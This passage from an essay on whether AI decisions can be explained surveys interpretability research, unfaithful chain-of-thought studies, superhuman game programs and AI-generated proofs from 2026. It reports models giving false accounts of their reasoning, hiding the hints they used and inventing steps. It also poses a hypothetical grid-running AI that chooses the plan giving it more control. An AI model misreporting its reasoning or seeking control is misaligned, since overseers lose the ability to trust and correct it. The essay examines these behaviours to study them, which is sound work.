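A month later, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reported tests on a related model. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in one large part of the model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The descriptions also helped the researchers' system write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

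The last test is the most impressive because it required using the descriptions in cases nobody had seen. Telling relevant passages from random text is much easier. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

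Even if these results hold up, a list of what neurons do doesn't explain a decision. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons of this kind. At ten seconds per description, someone could read the whole list in about 4,500 hours, whereas reading the weights of the largest models would take centuries. But the reader would still have to work out how the active neurons together produced a decision such as refusing a loan.

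### When a model explains itself

An easier way to get an explanation is to ask the model. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The researchers had found no sign of that method inside the model. According to Anthropic, the model learned to describe addition by imitating what people write, but had to develop its own way of adding.

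Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic found that this written reasoning only sometimes matches the computation that produces the answer. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, features for the square root of 64 were active at the right point. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it and made up steps that led to it.

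Yanda Chen and colleagues measured how often models mention such hints in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, for example a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, did so in 39 per cent.

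A model can follow a hint like that without writing anything down. Later in 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models had much more trouble concealing their reasoning when a task was too hard to do without written steps. So written reasoning may be most informative about difficult decisions, which are often the ones people most want to understand.

People also give false accounts of their decisions. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The pair furthest to the right was chosen by 40 per cent of the shoppers, and the pair furthest to the left by only 12 per cent. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position.

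The psychologists could still explain the shoppers' choices without relying on what the shoppers told them. Likewise, an AI's false account of its decision isn't evidence that no true account exists, but someone has to test what the AI says like any other guess. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) recommends changing the input to see whether the answer changes as the account implies, or looking for the stated reasons inside the model.

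This also affects the test that Deutsch accepted from Sam Altman, in which a future model would solve quantum gravity and tell the story of how it chose the problem. The story could be convincing even if the model had put it together afterwards from the way physicists talk about their work. Deutsch could answer that physicists' own stories aren't always accurate either, but that would make a good story weaker evidence of how the model had worked.

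### Giving up on complete explanations

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that years of work on the insides of networks have produced little of practical use. They compare networks to other complex systems, such as brains and the weather, which scientists can rarely explain by describing every part. They doubt that anyone could explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to understand, and recommend studying large-scale patterns of activity instead.

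Some researchers have also become less ambitious. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on a popular way of finding features, after simpler methods did better at recognising harmful requests. Neel Nanda, who leads the team and had worked out how the small network does clock arithmetic, later said that the most ambitious hopes for such work were probably dead.

This is a serious objection to waiting for a complete explanation before deciding whether to trust a model, but a much weaker one to claim 2, because an explanation doesn't have to be complete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who says that people can only interpret a network at some chosen level of precision. At the highest precision, the explanation would have to account for noise as well as what the network had learned. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves look for explanations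 at a higher level, the same level as "641 is prime". If they succeed, their work will support claim 2.

Some of the difficulty seems to come from the networks rather than the tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that models often have several routes to the same result, so removing one may change very little, which makes it hard to show that any of them is necessary. In medical examples, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model seemed to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some more clinically sound than others. An explanation of such a decision might be a list of a dozen partial reasons. A doctor could still use it to predict what the model would do with another patient, but it would be longer and easier to vary than the explanation of the clock.

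A good explanation should also account for a model's errors. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) therefore scores a proposed circuit by how often its answers match the full model's, including the wrong ones. A circuit that answers correctly where the model makes a mistake shows a way to do the task rather than how the model does it.

Failures to explain neural networks so far are weak evidence that they can't be explained in principle. The estimated share of interpretable neurons rose from 1.7 per cent to about 90 per cent in three years. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because researchers used different models and standards, but it would have been premature to conclude in 2023 that neurons were incomprehensible. The successes are also weak evidence that every decision can be explained, since researchers tend to publish the cases that worked.

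It would be stronger evidence against claim 2 if researchers accounted for nearly all of a model's activity during one decision and the account didn't help anyone predict another. Nobody has come close to accounting for that much of a large model's activity.

### New words for machine concepts

Some explanations may be missing because people have no words for them. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that machines' concepts differ from people's. A researcher who labels a feature with the nearest English word may therefore think they understand it when they don't. Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for machine concepts. Each word should be detailed enough to be useful and general enough to apply in many situations.

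In one experiment, researchers added a new word to a language model's vocabulary. They kept the model's existing weights fixed and adjusted only the numbers that represented the new word, until using it in a prompt had the effect they wanted. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

In a follow-up study later that year, Hewitt and other colleagues asked models what their new words meant. To check a definition, they put it into a prompt in place of the word and saw whether the model behaved the same way. This is a good test of a self-report because it doesn't depend on whether the definition sounds plausible. Some of the synonyms models offered had the same effect on the models as the new words but made no sense to people.

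These experiments mostly taught human concepts, such as length, to machines. Explaining an AI's decisions would require teaching machine concepts to people, which is harder because nobody can adjust a person's neurons until a word has the right effect. But people do sometimes learn concepts that nothing in ordinary life prepares them for. Physics students, for example, learn about "spin", a property of particles that isn't really rotation, by working through problems until they can use the concept correctly.

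The stranger machine concepts are, the more new words people would need to describe them. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses many of the same features when someone asks for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, including recognisable ones for smallness and oppositeness. It shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that machine concepts may not be so strange, although tools designed to find recognisable features are likely to miss the strangest ones.

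To show that they understood a strange feature, people would have to not only name it but also use the name correctly in cases they hadn't seen. Researchers can find out whether people can do this only by trying to teach them, as they did when they taught chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero.

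## What people have learned from superhuman players and provers

Games and mathematics are good tests of whether people can understand decisions they could not have made themselves, because there is little room to argue about whether a chess move forces a win or a proof is valid. But explaining why a move is right is different from explaining why a program chose it.

### Perfect chess

An endgame table lists every position with a few pieces on the board, along with the result of perfect play. To build one, a program starts from all the checkmates and works backwards. It marks the positions from which one side can give checkmate in one move, then those in which the other side can't avoid such a position, and so on until it finds nothing new. The tables for seven pieces, including the kings, cover more than 400 trillion positions.

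In 2006 Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a seven-piece chess position in which the stronger side needs 517 perfect moves to force a decisive capture. The Dutch writer and chess player Tim Krabbé had earlier played through a 262-move win. He compared the experience to being told the meaning of life, "but it's in Estonian", and thought a grandmaster understood the moves no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

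The table's decisions are still easy to explain. The program looks up the result of every legal move and plays the one that wins soonest. Anyone who knows this rule can say how the program would choose in any other position, so claim 2, that every decision has an explanation more general than its trace, holds for the table. But nobody can explain why the 200th move of the long win works when the alternatives fail. The only known answer is a tree of continuations far too large to read, although nobody has proved that no shorter one exists.

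The British computer scientist Donald Michie thought about this problem in terms of memory and calculation. A lookup table needs an enormous memory but hardly any calculation, while a program that works everything out from the rules needs little memory but an enormous amount of calculation. People can use only methods that need moderate amounts of both, a range Michie called the "human window". In *The Creative Computer* (1984), he and Rory Johnston argued that engineers should keep the machines that run things like power stations within this window.

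People can sometimes learn part of what a chess endgame table contains. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson bet the grandmaster Walter Browne that he couldn't win with a queen against a rook if a computer defended using the table. Textbooks treated this ending as a routine win. Perfect play would have taken 31 moves, and the rules allowed 50, but Browne failed. After studying the ending, he won from an equally difficult position by capturing the rook on the 50th move, though he was still much less efficient than perfect play.

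In the 1990s the English grandmaster John Nunn turned Thompson's five-piece tables into three books for players. The tables contain only results, so Nunn had to find the patterns himself. He looked for landmarks, such as positions where having to move is a disadvantage for either side, and worked out rules that a player could remember at the board. Unlike the tables, his rules have exceptions, but readers can apply them to positions that aren't in the books. His work supports claim 4 (that an unmodified person could understand the explanation within a lifetime) for many five-piece endings, but nobody has written a similar explanation of the 517-move win.

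### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

No one-sentence rule explains why AlphaZero chooses one move over another. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new ideas inside the program and tried to teach them to top players (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023; published in PNAS in 2025).

The researchers started with positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected with lines it rejected. They then looked for a direction in the network's internal activity, using as few units as possible, along which the selected line scored higher than the rejected ones. Each direction was a candidate concept, and the positions that scored highest on it served as examples.

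The next step eliminated about 98 per cent of the candidates. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet find the right moves in a concept's example positions, trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the others. They kept the concept only if this version learned more from the examples than from unrelated positions. They also wanted concepts that people didn't already have, so they kept only those they could reconstruct more accurately from the network's activity during AlphaZero's own games than from its activity during human games. This removed about a quarter of the remaining concepts.

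Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated above 2,700, a level held by only a few dozen players in the world. They first tried to find the best moves in a set of example positions. Then they studied AlphaZero's choices and the continuations it had considered, with no explanation in words. Finally they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, by 6, 16, 25 and 42 percentage points.

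These gains are weaker evidence of learning than they look. Each player had only about a dozen positions per round, so the gains ranged from one extra position to about five. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. There was also no comparison group to rule out other explanations. For example, a grandmaster who noticed that the answers were usually quiet, odd-looking moves could have scored higher in the last round without learning any of the concepts.

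Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That may be true of the concepts they taught, but they had already discarded those that a similar network couldn't learn from examples. This filter would probably have removed any AlphaZero concepts that no person could learn before a grandmaster saw them. The share rejected, 98 per cent, doesn't measure how much people can't learn, because many of the rejected directions may have been noise.

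The experiment has an advantage over Nunn's books because its concepts came from inside the network and separated the lines AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. They therefore partly explain why AlphaZero chose its moves, as well as why the moves are good. Still, the grandmasters had to supply their own reasons, and a player can find AlphaZero's move for a reason that played no part in AlphaZero's choice. The results modestly support claim 4 for a few hand-picked ideas.

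### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Teachers had long discouraged such moves because they let the opponent take solid territory along the fourth line. Some commentators thought move 37 was a mistake, and Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose the move about one time in 10,000.

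AlphaGo played the move because its search, guided by a second network that estimated who was winning, rated it above the more human ones. That explanation applies to every move AlphaGo chooses, and it leaves out which features of this position affected the second network's estimate. Players had more success explaining why the move was good. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo a few months earlier, was baffled at first, then saw how the stone worked with AlphaGo's others and called the move beautiful. Professionals came to think they had undervalued influence over the centre of the board, and fifth-line moves like this one became much more respectable.

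People could invent reasons for a single admired move afterwards, so how they played in later games is better evidence of learning. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, using a modern Go program to estimate each one's quality. The quality of play had barely changed for decades, but it rose soon after AlphaGo's victories, and players also began to try more new moves.

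Some of that improvement is probably memory. In another study, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that the gains were largest early in the game, where a player can repeat an opening that a program recommends. But in 2021 Shin and others reported that human play improved clearly only once free programs let players see the continuations the software was analyzing. If players had merely been copying, AlphaGo's published games should have helped more than they did. Professionals also have to play tournament games without a computer, so whatever they learned was in their own heads, as claim 4 requires.

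People have also learned to explain some of a superhuman program's mistakes. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They found that KataGo often fails to detect danger to its own stones when they form a closed loop. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied how to exploit this weakness and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program. He could predict what KataGo would miss in positions that were new to both him and the program. Because the moves were mistakes, this explains the program's choices rather than the merits of its moves.

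### Proofs too long to read

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Three years later the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that nobody could survey the proof, meaning read it from beginning to end and see that it worked. Mathematicians had to trust the machine, as a scientist trusts an instrument.

In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether someone could colour every whole number red or blue without giving all three members of any Pythagorean triple the same colour. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the two smaller numbers add up to the square of the largest (3² + 4² = 5²). They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. Their program split the possible colourings into about a trillion cases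 and produced a 200-terabyte proof, which another program checked. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250,000 years to read that much text.

People wrote the rules the program used to choose which number to colour next, so its choices aren't mysterious. But nobody knows why the colouring fails at 7,825 rather than at some other number. There may be no reason beyond the fact that 7,825 is the first number at which no colouring satisfies all the triples. The case supplies a complete record for claim 1, but no more general explanation of the theorem.

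### The AI proofs of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), they covered 372 families of results, which an internal model had produced from about 4,000 attempted problems. Many came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far.

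The best-known result was the Unique Games Conjecture. Suppose each person in a large group must be given a number from 1 to 100, and each rule links two people so that either one's number determines the other's. If all the rules can hold together, it is easy to find numbers that work, because one person's number settles those of everyone linked to them. The conjecture states that when not all the rules can hold together, and the range of numbers is large enough, it is NP-hard to distinguish a set of rules that can almost all hold together from a set of which hardly any can.

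The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, started reading that night. In messages that Aaronson published, she said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She had to ask Astra, an OpenAI model, to assemble clear statements from claims scattered throughout the text. She also saw almost at once that the paper's new idea was a "completely new bizarre code", unlike the codes researchers in the field normally use. She called it "alien craziness".

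Other readers soon made some progress with it. By 18 October, Lance Fortnow had got a more readable version from Claude, which his fellow blogger Gasarch (2026) linked to in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*. Later that month, *What the Machine Invented* (2026) identified the new part and described it in a paragraph. The new part consists of a rule that turns a long string of bits into a short one and a type of random noise. The noise hardly ever changes the rule's output, but any sufficiently rich family of simple tests on the long string will detect it at least one time in eight. An honest encoding therefore survives the noise, and anything else that survives must be simple enough for an existing theorem to handle.

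So the alien part fits into a familiar plan, and an expert can say what it is for. This beginning of an explanation took weeks, and it doesn't yet amount to understanding. Moshkovitz still suspects that there is a proof using a more natural code. If someone finds it, it may make clearer than the machine's proof does why the conjecture is true.

People followed a five-page proof much faster. If you spin a globe, the line through its poles stays where it is. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation that uses complex numbers maps some line into itself. The invariant subspace problem is whether something similar holds in infinitely many dimensions, with a smaller space of any size in place of the line. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released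 a proof by Claude that it doesn't always hold, which constructs a transformation with no such space.

Within five days, the mathematician Terence Tao had gone through the proof line by line on video. *Le « Mozart des maths » a tenté une expérience* (Lausson, 2026) reports that this took him a little over an hour, and that he accepted the proof but remained wary of relying on computer checks. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) found that three separate checking programs accept the formal version. It also notes that Anthropic's researchers had improved the presentation, which OpenAI seems not to have done for most of its papers. Of the autumn's proofs, this one gives the clearest support for claim 4, though Tao is not a typical reader.

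OpenAI announced in late October that its models had shown quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, to be mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Experts spent a month just establishing what the models had proved. According to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026), the written argument is 1,147 pages long. Reading it at Tao's pace of about 12 minutes a page would take some 230 hours, and these pages may well be harder.

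A committee of five experts checked the formal version first. Its paper, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), explains that a computer can settle whether such a proof is valid, but the difficult question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that the proof didn't properly credit the earlier work it built on. On 25 November the members released the rest of OpenAI's material without assessing it, and said they would organise meetings to help people understand it.

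The committee's experience shows that a person needs some understanding even to use a machine-checked proof. The members had to know what Yang–Mills theory is to notice that the theorem was too weak, but they could notice and correct this before they understood why the proof works.

The most extreme case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In November Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof that consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean and a short note. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years. Unlike the 200-terabyte proof, this one could be read in a lifetime, since at five seconds a line it would take about 12 years of full-time work. But someone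 who read every line might still not understand why the hypothesis is true.

### Rewriting a machine's proof

Long or confusing first proofs often become shorter. The Komlós conjecture says that, given any number of arrows of length at most 1, in any number of dimensions, you can reverse some of them so that no coordinate of their sum exceeds a fixed limit. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) describes what happened after an AI research agent proved it. The first proof was technical and used heavy machinery to reach a limit of about 7.5. Another AI-assisted proof lowered this to about 6.9. Much of the machinery turned out to be unnecessary for proving a worse limit, and Afonso Bandeira published a simplified version. Karingula and Lovett found a more elementary proof, and Nikhil Bansal wrote an account of a third one, explaining how it differs from earlier failed attempts.

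People probably understand an argument if they know which parts they can remove and what they would lose by removing them, or if they can get further with the same idea. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane, and Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians substantially improved on its result within weeks. AI also helped to find a counterexample to another conjecture, about whether shifted copies of a signal can cancel out, using 12 copies. Tao (2026), in *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*, points out that this counterexample lies only a little beyond the cases that people had already proved, which helps to explain its form. For example, its signal fades quickly, but not quickly enough to contradict an earlier theorem.

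These cases support claims 2 and 4 as far as the theorems are concerned. They also suggest that much of the trouble with machine proofs comes from how the machines write. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, had 30 experts spend two days grading solutions from five systems. The best system solved nine of the ten problems, but a third of its answers received negative average scores, and First Proof calls the systems' exposition generally weak. The mathematician Chaim Goodman-Strauss told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that OpenAI's paper on a three-dimensional tile contained new ideas but was "unnecessarily difficult to read".

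*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of the same propositions. On average, AI proofs cite results 111 places back and human proofs 86, because AI tends to rebuild an argument from the foundations where a person would cite a convenient shortcut. The more complex the proposition, the more likely the AI was to take a different route from the human proof. If that trend continues, the proofs that people most need help with will also be the least familiar. The study measured how the proofs were built and did not test whether AI proofs are harder to read, which is only an inference.

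### Why the machine tried that argument

This rewriting doesn't explain why a system chose one argument over another. Claude wrote the readable version of the Unique Games proof, but an OpenAI model had found the proof, so Claude's version can't be a report of how the discovery happened. The simpler proofs of the Komlós conjecture can't be either. They show that the result holds for reasons people can follow, which may not be the reasons that led the machine to it.

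Mathematicians are used to accepting results without knowing how they were found. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan said that a goddess gave him his formulas in dreams, and other people proved many of them without learning how he had really found them. This hardly matters for a theorem, because people can check the proof without knowing where the idea came from. To explain a machine's choice, researchers would have to trace its computation, which takes a person hours even for a prompt of tens of words.

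An AI's reason for choosing an answer matters more when several answers would work. If the AI that runs a power grid proposes a sound repair plan, engineers can confirm that the plan will work without knowing why the AI proposed it. But if there were ten sound plans and the AI chose the one that gave it more control over the grid, a perfect explanation of why the plan works would leave out the AI's reason for choosing it, which is what the engineers would most need to know.

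The proofs that people have understood are also not a representative sample of what machines can do. OpenAI's model produced no result for most of the 4,000 problems it attempted, and mathematicians begin with the proofs that are short, important or close to their own work. The hardest proofs have been available for only weeks. If many mathematicians work on the Riemann proof for decades and still can't replace its 17 million lines with anything a person can reason with, that will be much stronger evidence against claim 4 than the early complaints about the Unique Games paper are.
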